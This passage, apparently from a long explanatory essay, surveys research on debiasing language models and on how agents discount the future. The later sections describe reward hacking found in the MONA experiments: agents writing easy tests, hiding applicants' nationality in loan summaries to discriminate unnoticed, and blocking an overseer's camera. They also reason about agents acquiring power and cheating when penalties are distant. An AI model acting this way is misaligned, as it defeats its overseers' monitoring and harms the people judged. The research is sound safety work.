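The remedy barely reduced Llama's bias at a strength that preserved its abilities. Reducing Qwen's social and response biases did little harm to its abilities, but reducing its judgment biases did a lot. Its accuracy on one set of medical exam questions fell by as much as 50.5 points.

Huang and colleagues also steered with 100 random directions, which reduced bias about as much as the learned ones. None of the eight comparisons showed a difference larger than chance could explain. They argue that the learned directions were slightly better overall, but the random ones did better in three of the eight comparisons.

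A direction learned from one family of biases also worked almost as well on the other three. But random directions worked too, so the likelier explanation is that any disturbance to the network lowers the bias score, rather than that the effect carries over. For example, a model that answers at random no longer prefers the first option, so a damaged model can appear less biased. In preliminary trials, steering at a strength of 1 or more cut accuracy on questions as simple as the capital of France from 100 percent to zero.

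Steering also requires access to the network's internal numbers, which users of most commercial models don't have. The directions for Llama and Qwen had almost nothing in common, so each model needs its own.

### Warnings and longer reasoning

The simplest remedy is a warning in the prompt, which any user can add. *Forewarning Artificial Intelligence about Cognitive Biases* (Wang and Redelmeier, 2025) tested an OpenAI model on ten medical cases, with or without the sentence "Please keep in mind cognitive biases and other pitfalls of reasoning".

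Glover's *In the era of AI, cognitive biases are not exclusive to humans* reports that the warning made answers more than 50 percent longer and that they discussed cognitive bias over 100 times as often. A doctor could easily mistake these answers for careful ones, but only 5 percent identified the right bias, and 16 percent discussed anchoring, which was irrelevant to all ten cases.

A general instruction can even make matters worse. Huang and colleagues told models to think carefully and decide only on the objective facts. For each kind of bias, they measured how often a model's answer matched the one it gave to the same question without the biasing detail:

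| Bias | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| In-group bias | 44.7% | 51.7% |
| Framing effect | 17.7% | 24.3% |
| Halo effect (one good trait colours the whole judgement) | 57.9% | 44.6% |
| Hyperbolic discounting (overvaluing immediate rewards) | 42.8% | 21.8% |

The same instruction to think carefully reduced favouritism a little but seems to have made a form of short-termism much worse. Some of that worsening may not be bias, because the score counts every changed answer as an error, and thinking carefully could give a model good reasons to change its answer. Even so, a developer who tested the instruction only on in-group bias would miss its effect on decisions about the future.

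Reasoning before answering takes time and computing power, and its benefits are uneven. It halved conformity in Soffer and colleagues' experiment, but the reasoning models in the hiring game were among the most stratified. Models can also use reasoning to justify an answer that a hint has already determined. In Chua and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 was easily misled although it reasoned step by step. When they checked 1,040 answers that followed a bias, the reasoning hardly ever mentioned the influence. In one test set, 27.2 percent of GPT-3.5's answers contained biased reasoning that was logically coherent, so a reader looking for faulty logic would not have found any. Consistency training reduced this share to 15.1 percent.

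### Five exercises borrowed from psychology

A model may do better with specific steps than with a general warning. Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Debias It Yourself*, took five exercises from a programme that psychologists developed to help people break habits of prejudice, and turned each into three instructions. Here is how they apply to the claim that women are too emotional to be good leaders:

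| Exercise | Steps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotype replacement | Recognise the stereotype, consider why it may be wrong, replace it | Leadership depends on skill and experience |
| Counter-stereotypical imaging | Recognise the stereotype, imagine someone who contradicts it, add details | Jacinda Ardern led New Zealand calmly through several crises |
| Individuation | Turn from the group to the person, gather facts, adjust the judgement | Angela Merkel governed Germany steadily for 16 years |
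| Perspective taking | Adopt the person's viewpoint, imagine her experience, use it in the answer | People may call a woman emotional for behaviour they praise in men |
| Positive contact | Recall a good encounter with a member of the group, describe it, draw a lesson | A woman led her team well under pressure |

The last exercise fits a language model awkwardly. It has no colleagues to remember, so it makes up an encounter.

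Raj and colleagues gave models the exercises in three ways. "Train" fine-tunes the model on several hundred biased statements and worked corrections, which another model wrote. "Show" puts the steps in the prompt, with or without a worked example. "Revise" lets the model answer normally, then returns the answer with the steps and asks the model to remove any bias. They tested three models on five existing social-bias benchmarks that they had not used in training.

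One of these, CrowS-Pairs, measures how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to a less stereotyped version of it. An even-handed model scores 50:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 65.2 | 66.1 | 63.5 |
| Train | 64.2 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| Show, steps only | 49.7 | 56.4 | 37.1 |
| Show, steps and one example | 20.9 | 25.0 | 22.4 |
| Revise | 45.8 | 48.2 | 47.7 |
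| Train and revise | 49.1 | 47.3 | 45.3 |

Training alone achieved almost nothing. It brought no reliable improvement on any benchmark for the two larger models, although the few hundred training examples may have been too few. When Raj and colleagues averaged the rankings over all five benchmarks, revision with training and revision without it took the top two places on every model, ahead of eleven earlier methods.

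It isn't clear whether the psychological content of the exercises reduced the bias, because all five worked about equally well and every revision prompt also ended with a plain request to remove bias. An earlier prompting method, Self-Debias, scored between 46.8 and 52.5 on CrowS-Pairs. Comparing the exercises with a bare request to revise would show what they add.

To test carry-over, Raj and colleagues drew the training examples from one kind of bias, such as gender, and measured others, such as age and religion. These other biases fell by up to 14.8 percentage points. On the smallest model, all five exercises helped after training on gender, with positive contact helping most and stereotype replacement least. This is encouraging, but the test is easier than it sounds for revision, because an instruction to look for a stereotype applies to religion as readily as to gender. All the benchmarks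 concern social stereotypes, so they don't show whether the exercises would help with framing or anchoring, which involve no stereotype to replace.

Nearly every version kept or improved the models' accuracy on questions about everyday cause and effect and school science. The exception was "show" with an example, which lowered accuracy on the everyday questions in two models. Raj and colleagues did not test long conversations or problems that need many steps of reasoning. Revision doubled the running time, from 2.7 to 5.5 seconds per answer on the smallest model. A company could therefore reserve revision for decisions about people, if it can reliably tell which requests involve them.

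### When a remedy overshoots

A remedy can overcorrect and leave a model further from neutral than it was before. On CrowS-Pairs, the unaltered models scored 14 to 16 points above the neutral score of 50, and adding the steps and one example moved them to 25 to 29 points below it.

With the same prompt, all three models got a perfect bias score of zero on a benchmark of questions about people. This is suspicious because a model would get the same score by always answering that there was not enough information, even when the text names the person.

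Overcorrection is easier to see in another of Raj and colleagues' experiments, where the smallest model completed sentences such as "The gay person was regarded as". These are the percentages of completions that a classifier labelled negative:

| Person described | No remedy | Show, steps only | Revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black person | 34.2% | 1.0% | 8.0% |
| White person | 11.8% | 9.0% | 12.8% |
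| Gay person | 34.2% | 2.6% | 16.2% |
| Straight person | 36.0% | 17.6% | 18.4% |
| Woman | 3.4% | 2.8% | 10.2% |
| Man | 6.0% | 6.8% | 13.0% |

Showing the steps greatly reduced the number of negative descriptions, but the average gap within the three pairs stayed at about 9 points. The model had described Black people more negatively than white people, and this gap reversed. Revision cut the average gap to about 3 points, because descriptions of Black people became much less negative, but it made descriptions of both women and men more negative.

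A model can also score well by refusing to answer. Raj and colleagues had GPT-5.5 grade answers to 50 prompts that invite hurtful completions. Training and revision together cut the harm score from 0.96 to 0.10 out of 6, but raised the score for refusing or deflecting from 0.10 to 1.94 out of 2. Revision alone kept most answers usable but reduced the harm score only to 0.76.

A medical model that has learned to disregard ancestry could miss sickle-cell disease, which is much more common in people of African descent. In Wu and colleagues' hiring game, the bonus for variety likewise penalised correct choices when groups really differed. Developers therefore have to test a remedy both on cases where a detail such as ancestry should affect the answer and on cases where it should not.

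### Changing what surrounds the model

Some remedies change the model's input rather than the model itself. An agent, like the council's home-care program, cannot react to a group label it never receives, so hiding labels works for any task or wording unless other details reveal the group, as dialect did in Hofmann and colleagues' trials. Hiding labels also removes information that a doctor might need.

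Randomising the order of options carries over just as well, but does less than it seems to. Imagine a model that picks whichever boiler comes first 80 percent of the time and the better boiler the remaining 20 percent. If a seller always lists the worse boiler first, it wins 80 percent of the time. With a random order, the better boiler wins

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 100% = 60%

When the order is randomised, no seller can gain from it, but chance still settles four out of five decisions. Asking in both orders and accepting only matching answers shows which choices depend on the order, but takes twice as many queries. In Huang and colleagues' test, Qwen's choice depended on the order in 66 of 100 comparisons, so this check would have left only 34 usable answers.

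Pooling different models reduces bias when they err in different directions. If one model overestimates a patient's risk by 6 points and two others underestimate it by 2 points and 1 point, their average is only 1 point too high. If all three overestimate it, by 6, 5 and 4 points, the average is still 5 points too high.

Majority voting can even strengthen a shared bias. The three models in CogBias each chose the first option in an opinion question about 78 percent of the time. If they chose independently, at least two of the three would choose it

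0.78³ + 3 × 0.78² × 0.22 ≈ 88%

of the time. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text and go through similar tuning, so they probably share many biases. The models in a pool also need to answer separately, because models that see one another's answers tend to conform.

### Human reviewers

Wilson and colleagues (2025) found that people who review a model's recommendations adopt its bias, although a reviewer who checks each one could in principle catch any bias, including one that nobody anticipated. A medical trial reported by McKnight's Senior Living had a similar result. Clinicians diagnosed written cases of acute respiratory failure, some with help from an AI model. Standard models made their diagnoses more accurate, while systematically biased ones made them less accurate.

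Warnings may work better on the person reviewing a model's output than on the model. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested a remedy that relies on a framing effect. In medical experiments, they described the same error rate in two ways, such as "wrong 20 percent of the time" or "right 80 percent of the time". When the description stressed errors, people followed fewer wrong suggestions and were less likely to adopt the system's bias.

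A reviewer can also write down a decision before seeing the model's, so the first judgement is independent. This protects against any bias in the model, familiar or not, but leaves the reviewer's own biases in place. It also means doing the work twice, which removes much of the reason for using the model.

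## Whether agents can be built to care about the long term

Short-termism looks easier to prevent than framing effects or favouritism, because a designer can often set how much an agent cares about the future with a single number, the discount rate. Choosing that number is hard. Economists disagree about the right rate, and language models do not seem to have a stable rate. Some safety researchers would prefer agents that look only a step or two ahead, because such agents have less reason to gather power.

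### Two ways to discount

Exponential discounting removes the same fraction of an outcome's value for every day of delay. An amount *A* that arrives after *D* days is worth

*V* = *A* × *e*^(−*kD*)

today, where *k* is the discount rate. Hyperbolic discounting uses a different formula,

*V* = *A* ÷ (1 + *kD*)

which takes off a large fraction for the first few days and a smaller one for each day after that. Story, Moutoussis and Dolan (2016), in *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, report that in many experiments the hyperbolic formula fits people's choices better.

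Suppose an agent chooses between 100 units of money now and 120 in three days, and then between the same two amounts with both put off by 30 days:

| Rule | 100 now | 120 in 3 days | 100 in 30 days | 120 in 33 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, *k* = 0.1 | 100 | 92.3 | 25.0 | 27.9 |
| Exponential, *k* = 0.1 | 100 | 88.9 | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| Exponential, *k* = 0.05 | 100 | 103.3 | 22.3 | 23.0 |

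The hyperbolic agent prefers the 120 when both rewards are a month away, but switches to the 100 when it is five days away and still takes it when it is available immediately. Neither exponential agent ever switches, because three extra days always multiply a reward's value by the same number, *e*^(−3*k*).

People do something similar. According to *Hyperbolic discounting* (Said, 2018), the psychologist George Ainslie found that many people would take $50 immediately over $100 in six months, but would not take $50 in three months over $100 in nine. *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* notes that researchers have widely proposed that such reversals explain impulsive choices that defeat people's own long-term plans.

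In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the economist Strotz (1955) considered whether someone who plans her spending over several years will keep to the plan if she is free to reconsider and nothing unexpected happens. If the weight she gives a future year depends on how far away it is, she will keep to her plan only if she discounts at a constant rate. For example, in 1956 she decides how to divide money between 1957 and 1958. With a constant rate, the relative importance of those two years is the same when 1957 arrives, so she makes the same decision again. If the rate is not constant, their relative importance changes and she revises the plan.

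An agent that reverses its preferences can lose money as Omohundro's traveller did. Suppose the hyperbolic agent owns a promise of 100 units in 30 days. It pays 1 unit to exchange this for a promise of 120 units in 33 days. Thirty days later, it pays another unit to exchange that promise for 100 units immediately. It ends up with the 100 units it would have received anyway, less the 2 units it paid for the exchanges.

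Strotz saw two sensible responses for a person who knows she will change her mind. She can remove the later choice, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast, or attach a penalty to it. Or she can choose the best plan among those she will follow. The designer of an artificial agent can more simply program it with a constant discount rate.

### When the risk is unknown

However, a hyperbolic curve need not be a mistake if the agent discounts because a promised reward may never arrive. If the risk of losing the reward is the same every day and the agent knows how large it is, the chance of receiving the reward falls exponentially with the delay, and so should the reward's value. The biologist Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, considered an agent that does not know how large the risk is.

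Suppose a promise is equally likely to be safe, with a 1 percent chance of failing each day, or risky, with a 20 percent chance. Its average chance of surviving three days is 74 percent, so 120 in three days is worth about 89 and the agent should take 100 now. After 30 days nearly all the risky promises have failed, so the average chance of survival falls only slightly over the next three days, from 37.0 to 35.9 percent. That makes 100 in 30 days worth 37 and 120 in 33 days worth 43, so the agent should plan to wait for the 120. An agent using ordinary probability theory can therefore make the same choices as the hyperbolic agent.

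Sozou's version allows every possible daily hazard λ and gives each a probability density of (1/*k*)*e*^(−λ/*k*), so that small hazards are likelier than large ones. Averaging the survival curves gives

∫ (1/*k*) *e*^(−λ/*k*) *e*^(−λ*D*) dλ = 1 ÷ (1 + *kD*)

which is exactly the hyperbolic formula.

This justifies the shape of the curve but not breaking the plan. If the promise is still good on day 30, it is almost certainly one of the safe ones. The chance that it lasts another three days is then 97 percent, which makes the 120 worth about 116, so the agent should wait as planned. An agent that takes the 100 at that point has ignored the evidence from the past month. A designer can therefore have the agent estimate the risk separately and update the estimate, instead of building the risk into the discount rate.

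### A factor of 0.99

In reinforcement learning, designers usually express the same idea as a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. The agent learns to maximise

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + γ³*r*₃ + …

where *r*₀ is the reward at the present step, *r*₁ the reward at the next step, and so on. This is exponential discounting in steps. Small differences in γ have very large effects:

| Discount factor per step | Weight of a reward 100 steps away | 1,000 steps away | Steps until the weight halves |
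|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 0.999 | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

Designers often choose a discount factor below 1 for technical reasons. It keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task has no end, and it usually makes learning easier because distant rewards are hard to predict. An agent can therefore become short-sighted even though nobody decided that the future matters less.

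How much an agent cares about the long term depends on the length of its time step as well as its discount factor. For example, an agent might be able to pay $1 today to service a machine and prevent a breakdown that would cost $50 in a year. If it decides once a day with a factor of 0.99, the breakdown counts as 50 × 0.99³⁶⁵, or about $1.30, and the agent services the machine. If it decides once an hour with the same factor, the breakdown counts as practically nothing, so the agent doesn't service the machine.

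Tasks that end also limit an agent's horizon. If training stops counting rewards once a program passes its tests, the agent's score doesn't depend on whether anyone can maintain the program next year, even with a discount factor of 1.

### Objectives without a single discount rate

One alternative is to maximise the average reward per step over the long run. An agent with this objective would rather earn 5 units a day for ever than take 100 today and earn 4 a day afterwards. But it is indifferent to any one-off loss, even of a million units, because a single loss spread over an unlimited future does not lower the average. It is also indifferent to whether the 5 units a day begin tomorrow or in a thousand years.

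Ecologists use a related measure, reward per unit of time, for animals looking for food. Story and colleagues show that it can produce hyperbolic choices without any discount rate. Suppose an agent can earn 100 for ten days of work, or 120 for the same work plus three days of waiting, and can start again as soon as it has collected. Taking the 100 earns 100 ÷ 10 = 10 units a day, and waiting for the 120 earns 120 ÷ 13 = 9.2. If both rewards take 30 days longer, the rates are 2.5 and 2.8, so the 120 is better. Waiting counts against the 120 because the agent could be earning something else in that time, even though later rewards matter just as much to it. In Story and colleagues' example, a lawyer paid by the hour might skip the queue at a good café on a working day but join it at the weekend.

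A designer can also have the agent count all rewards equally, without discounting, up to a fixed date and ignore everything later. But the agent may then make the kind of mistake that chess programs make when they delay a loss until just beyond the last move they search.

An agent can use many discount factors at once. *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* describes one made of small learners, each with its own exponential factor. If the factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight of a reward *D* steps away is

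∫ γ^*D* dγ = 1 ÷ (1 + *D*)

so the whole agent discounts hyperbolically although every part of it discounts exponentially. With 200 learners the match was almost perfect. Such an agent gives distant rewards more weight than most of its parts do, but it can also reverse its plans.

### What language models choose

Nobody sets a language model's discount rate for decisions about money, so researchers have tried to infer one from its choices. Mazeika and colleagues, who found the troubling exchange rates between human lives, also asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum at which the model would be indifferent between the two. If that sum was $2,000 after a year, for example, the model gave money a year away half the weight of money now.

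GPT-4o's choices closely followed a hyperbola, and an exponential curve fitted them badly. The hyperbolic fit was better in larger models. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future, but the shape of the curve does not establish this. A hyperbola that halves the value in the first month leaves less than 2 percent after 60 months, while an exponential curve with a rate of 1 percent a month leaves 55 percent. Mazeika and colleagues also left models without consistent curves out of the main analysis, so the result does not cover those models.

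*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) gave models choices between smaller sums sooner and larger sums later, with later sums of roughly $25 to $85. A model should be more willing to wait when the premium is larger and less willing when the delay is longer. The fitted choices of most models, including several that reason before answering, did not show this pattern, so there is no clear answer to whether those models discount too steeply.

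In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) show that a model can seem patient on one test and not on another. They first used a standard questionnaire of 27 choices. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, had a hyperbolic discount rate of 0.0025 per day, compared with about 0.013 for people. At these rates, $100 in 100 days is worth $80 now to the model and $43 to a typical person. A Claude model and a Gemini model seemed even more patient, at 0.0016.

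They then varied the later sum in each question until the Qwen model changed its answer. The sums at which it switched implied a median rate of 0.018 and a maximum of 0.657. When the model reasoned first, it changed its answer in only 10 of the 27 questions. In one of the others, it took $31 today over $620 in a week, and its stated reason was that immediate money is useful. When the later sum was $85, it had also mentioned inflation, which could hardly matter within a week. The human participants did not take this second test, so the comparison with people holds only for the questionnaire.

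### Can models use a deadline?

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested 30 models on something with a right answer. Each model chose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. Some prompts set a deadline of one, two or five years, by which only the $20,000 could arrive. Others set no deadline. The researchers presented the options in both orders:

| Model | Took the ten-year sum, no deadline, when it came second | When it came first | Correct choices with a deadline of 1 to 5 years |
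|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 92% | 100% | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% | at least 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% | 100% |

Without a deadline, Haiku and Sonnet mostly chose whichever option came second, so their averages of 62 and 55 percent could be mistaken for moderate patience. The small Qwen model preferred the long-term option in either order but, with a deadline, mostly picked the first option, even when the money would arrive years too late.

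The best models used the deadline correctly, which is evidence that language models can reason about time. But the preference for the ten-year sum is only weak evidence of concern for the future. Even the smallest such sum, $100,000, was equivalent to a return of about 18 percent a year on the $20,000, so an ordinary investor would choose it too. The Claude models may also have simply chosen the early money whenever the deadline was under ten years, a rule that works on these questions but would fail on others.

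### A preference located inside a model

If a model's choices are unstable, a developer might try to control them by changing the model's internal values. Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for the parts of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 that influence choices about time. They ran the model on two prompts with different deadlines, copied one part's internal values from one run into the other, and checked whether the choice changed. Several methods of this kind pointed to the upper half of the network, especially the component in layer 24 that moves information between positions in the text.

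In these layers, the model ordered time periods from seconds to centuries. Just before the answer began, this graded information turned into a simple preference for the early or the late option. Activation steering raised the relative odds of long-term answers by a factor of about 3.4, but stronger steering damaged the text.

This is evidence that the model represents time in an orderly way even though its choices are disorderly. It is less clear that the researchers found a preference, because the same layers also carried unrelated information about the reliability of a chain of reasoning. The method also needs to be repeated in larger models before anyone could rely on it to keep an agent far-sighted.

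### Choosing for oneself and advising a user

A model that chooses between two sums of money receives neither, so its answer may reflect its estimate of what a sensible person would prefer, or the role its prompt describes. Most uses depend on whether the model can give advice that suits the user.

*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested how twelve models chose between sums of about 20 cents at different dates. The models were told to be future-oriented or present-oriented, or to act as an AI, a finance minister, a man, a woman or a person living in Iran, Europe or the United States. The main measure was the difference in a model's discount factor between the future-oriented and present-oriented instructions. The largest possible difference was 0.33.

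Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, both of which reason before answering, came close to it. They also made future-oriented choices when told to act as an AI. GPT-4o discounted more steeply when told to think of the future, but that may be a misreading of the answer format rather than impatience. Models had to return only the number of the question at which they switched to the later sum. A patient agent switches early, so a low number meant patience.

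None of the twelve models varied its choices by country. Mazyaki and colleagues consider this a failure to personalise, but a financial adviser who assumed a client was impatient because she lived in Iran would be stereotyping her. Role-play is also a poor guide to what people want. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues had the larger Qwen3-8B play a heroin user and let it reason, it chose the later sum in 22 of 27 questions and wrote about recovery, whereas real heroin users discount future rewards more steeply than other people.

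Good advice depends on the user's circumstances, not on the model's own discount rate. Suppose a user can have $1,000 now or $1,100 in a year. If she owes money on a credit card at 20 percent interest, she should take the $1,000 and repay debt with it, which saves her $200 in interest over the year. If she has no debts and her savings earn 4 percent, she should wait. An adviser that applied any discount rate of its own to both cases could get one of them wrong.

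The user may also want different things at different times. Suppose she asks an agent to save $300 a month and then, in a shop, tells it to spend the money. An agent that always obeys the latest instruction would let her abandon the plan on impulse. One that holds her to the plan would prevent this, but it might also stop her from spending the money when she has a new and good reason to. She could decide in advance how binding the plan should be, for example by having the agent wait 24 hours before it releases savings.

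### Ramsey's rule and the cost of climate change

The user's own aims cannot settle decisions that mainly affect other people, especially people not yet born. Economists often approach these with a rule from the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey:

*r* = δ + η*g*

Here *r* is the discount rate for money, and δ is the rate of pure time preference, the rate at which wellbeing counts for less merely because it comes later. *g* is the growth rate of income per person, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If our descendants will be richer than we are, a dollar will do less for them, so even someone who cares about them as much as about herself has a reason to discount money.

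Nicholas Stern, who led a review of climate change for the British government in 2006, and William Nordhaus, an American economist who criticised it, put different numbers into this rule:

| | Stern | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference δ | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Value of η | 1 | 2 |
| Growth *g* | 1.3% | 2% |
| Discount rate *r* | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| Present value of a $1 trillion loss in 100 years | about $250 billion | about $4 billion |

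A measure that cost $100 billion today and prevented the loss would be a bargain at Stern's rate and a waste at Nordhaus's.

The dispute over δ, the rate at which future wellbeing is discounted, is about impartiality. At 1.5 percent a year, the wellbeing of someone living a century from now counts for 22 percent of ours. Ramsey himself thought such discounting indefensible, and a person's date of birth does seem as arbitrary a reason to give them less weight as a group label. Stern set δ at 0.1 percent only to account for the chance that humanity dies out, which at that rate is about 10 percent over a century.

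Nordhaus's best argument is that the money could be invested instead. If investments earn 5.5 percent a year, $4 billion invested today will grow to $1 trillion in a century. Spending $100 billion to prevent the loss would then leave our descendants poorer than investing the $100 billion for them. A critic can answer that nobody is likely to leave such a fund untouched for a hundred years, and that money may not make up for lost lives or species. But a δ near zero can require extreme sacrifices. If countless generations will follow, even a tiny permanent gain for each of them could outweigh nearly all the comforts of people alive now.

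Most of the gap comes from η and *g* rather than from impatience, δ. If Nordhaus accepted Stern's δ and kept his other numbers, his rate would be 4.1 percent and the loss would count as $17 billion, still far below $250 billion. *g* is a forecast of growth, and η is a judgement about how much more a dollar matters to the poor. An agent could improve the forecast, but better data would not settle the judgement.

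Uncertainty about growth or interest rates favours a lower discount rate for the distant future, for the same mathematical reason as in Sozou's argument. If rates of 1.4 and 5.5 percent are equally likely, the loss has an average present value of about $125 billion. A single rate of 2.1 percent would give the same value, and this is lower than the midpoint of 3.45 percent. Said describes a more realistic model by Farmer and Geanakoplos, in which interest rates fluctuate at random and the best discount curve for the far future is hyperbolic.

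Growth can also be negative. If a disaster would leave people poorer each year, η*g* drops below zero, and a dollar after the disaster could be worth more than a dollar now. An agent with a fixed rate of 5.5 percent would overlook this when it matters most. A planning agent should therefore show its user how the recommendation changes with δ, η and *g*, instead of hiding one set of values inside its objective.

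### Why a short horizon might be safer

So far the assumption has been that more concern for the future is better. Many safety researchers worry about the opposite, because money, computing power and control are useful for almost any distant goal. Suppose an agent earns 1 unit of reward per step. It could spend ten steps earning nothing while it acquires more computers, and afterwards earn 1.1 units per step for ever. This pays if

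1.1 × γ¹⁰ > 1

At a discount factor of 0.99, the left side is 0.995, so the agent doesn't acquire the computers. With the same goal and a discount factor of 0.999, the left side is 1.089, so the agent acquires them.

A short horizon also has dangers, because the agent gives little weight to later penalties. Suppose it can gain 1 unit by cheating but will lose 100 when it is caught 500 steps later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent counts that loss as only 0.66, so cheating is worthwhile. With a factor of 0.999, it counts the loss as about 61. Far-sighted agents have more reason to gather resources but also more reason to protect their reputation, at least while people can still detect and punish misconduct.

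Mazeika and colleagues measured whether language models prefer outcomes that would give them power. As models got larger, their preferences went further against power that depends on force. Models moderately favoured other kinds of power, and this preference did not rise or fall steadily with size. These results are mildly reassuring, but the experiment did not test whether the more patient models had a stronger preference for power.

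### Training one step at a time

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to keep useful foresight without giving an agent a reason to plan far ahead by itself. The method is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward by doing something its designers did not want. Reward hacking is especially hard to detect when the agent sets it up in one step and gets the reward in a later one.

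Their method trains the agent to maximise only

immediate reward + approval

at each step, as if γ were 0. The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer gives it without waiting to see what happens, so the agent earns nothing extra from a plan whose benefits the overseer does not understand. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while this one has an incentive to influence only the present step, including the overseer's opinion of it.

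Farquhar and colleagues compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings:

| Task | What ordinary training produced | What the new method produced |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Tests that were correct but too easy, and poor programs | A lower score in training, but better programs |
| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Summaries that secretly conveyed nationality | Decisions that did not depend on nationality |
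| Push one box into a hole in a simple grid world, watched by a camera | An agent that blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes | An agent that pushed in one box |

In the loan task, the decision scored as correct always matched the applicant's nationality but matched her finances only 70 percent of the time, so an agent could score higher by discriminating. A second model penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent's longer horizon let it learn to discriminate unnoticed by changing its tone. It described a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having very little debt relative to income, and an otherwise identical English applicant as having very little money to spare. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality, the ordinary agent's accuracy fell sharply, while the shorter-horizon agent's stayed the same.

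The experiments are small. The first two tasks have only two steps and use Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from 2024. In the grid world, longer planning horizons made the agent more likely to cheat, but it needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task at all when the approval was unreliable.

The method also cannot prevent a trick that fits into a single step, such as flattering a user or writing a program that just lists the expected test answers. It fails if the approval depends on results. When Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on the decisions of a second, unchanging model, the agent learned to pass that model hints about nationality. The agent also gives up good plans that its overseer cannot understand. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer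 would probably not have approved it. Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend the method for present systems and intend it for much more capable ones.

An agent trained this way can still serve long-term goals. If its overseers approve of flood barriers whose benefits will come in 80 years, it could recommend one without having any incentive to control what happens in those 80 years. But its concern for the future comes from the overseers. If they care little about anything beyond the next election or the next quarter's profits, the agent will learn to recommend what they like.
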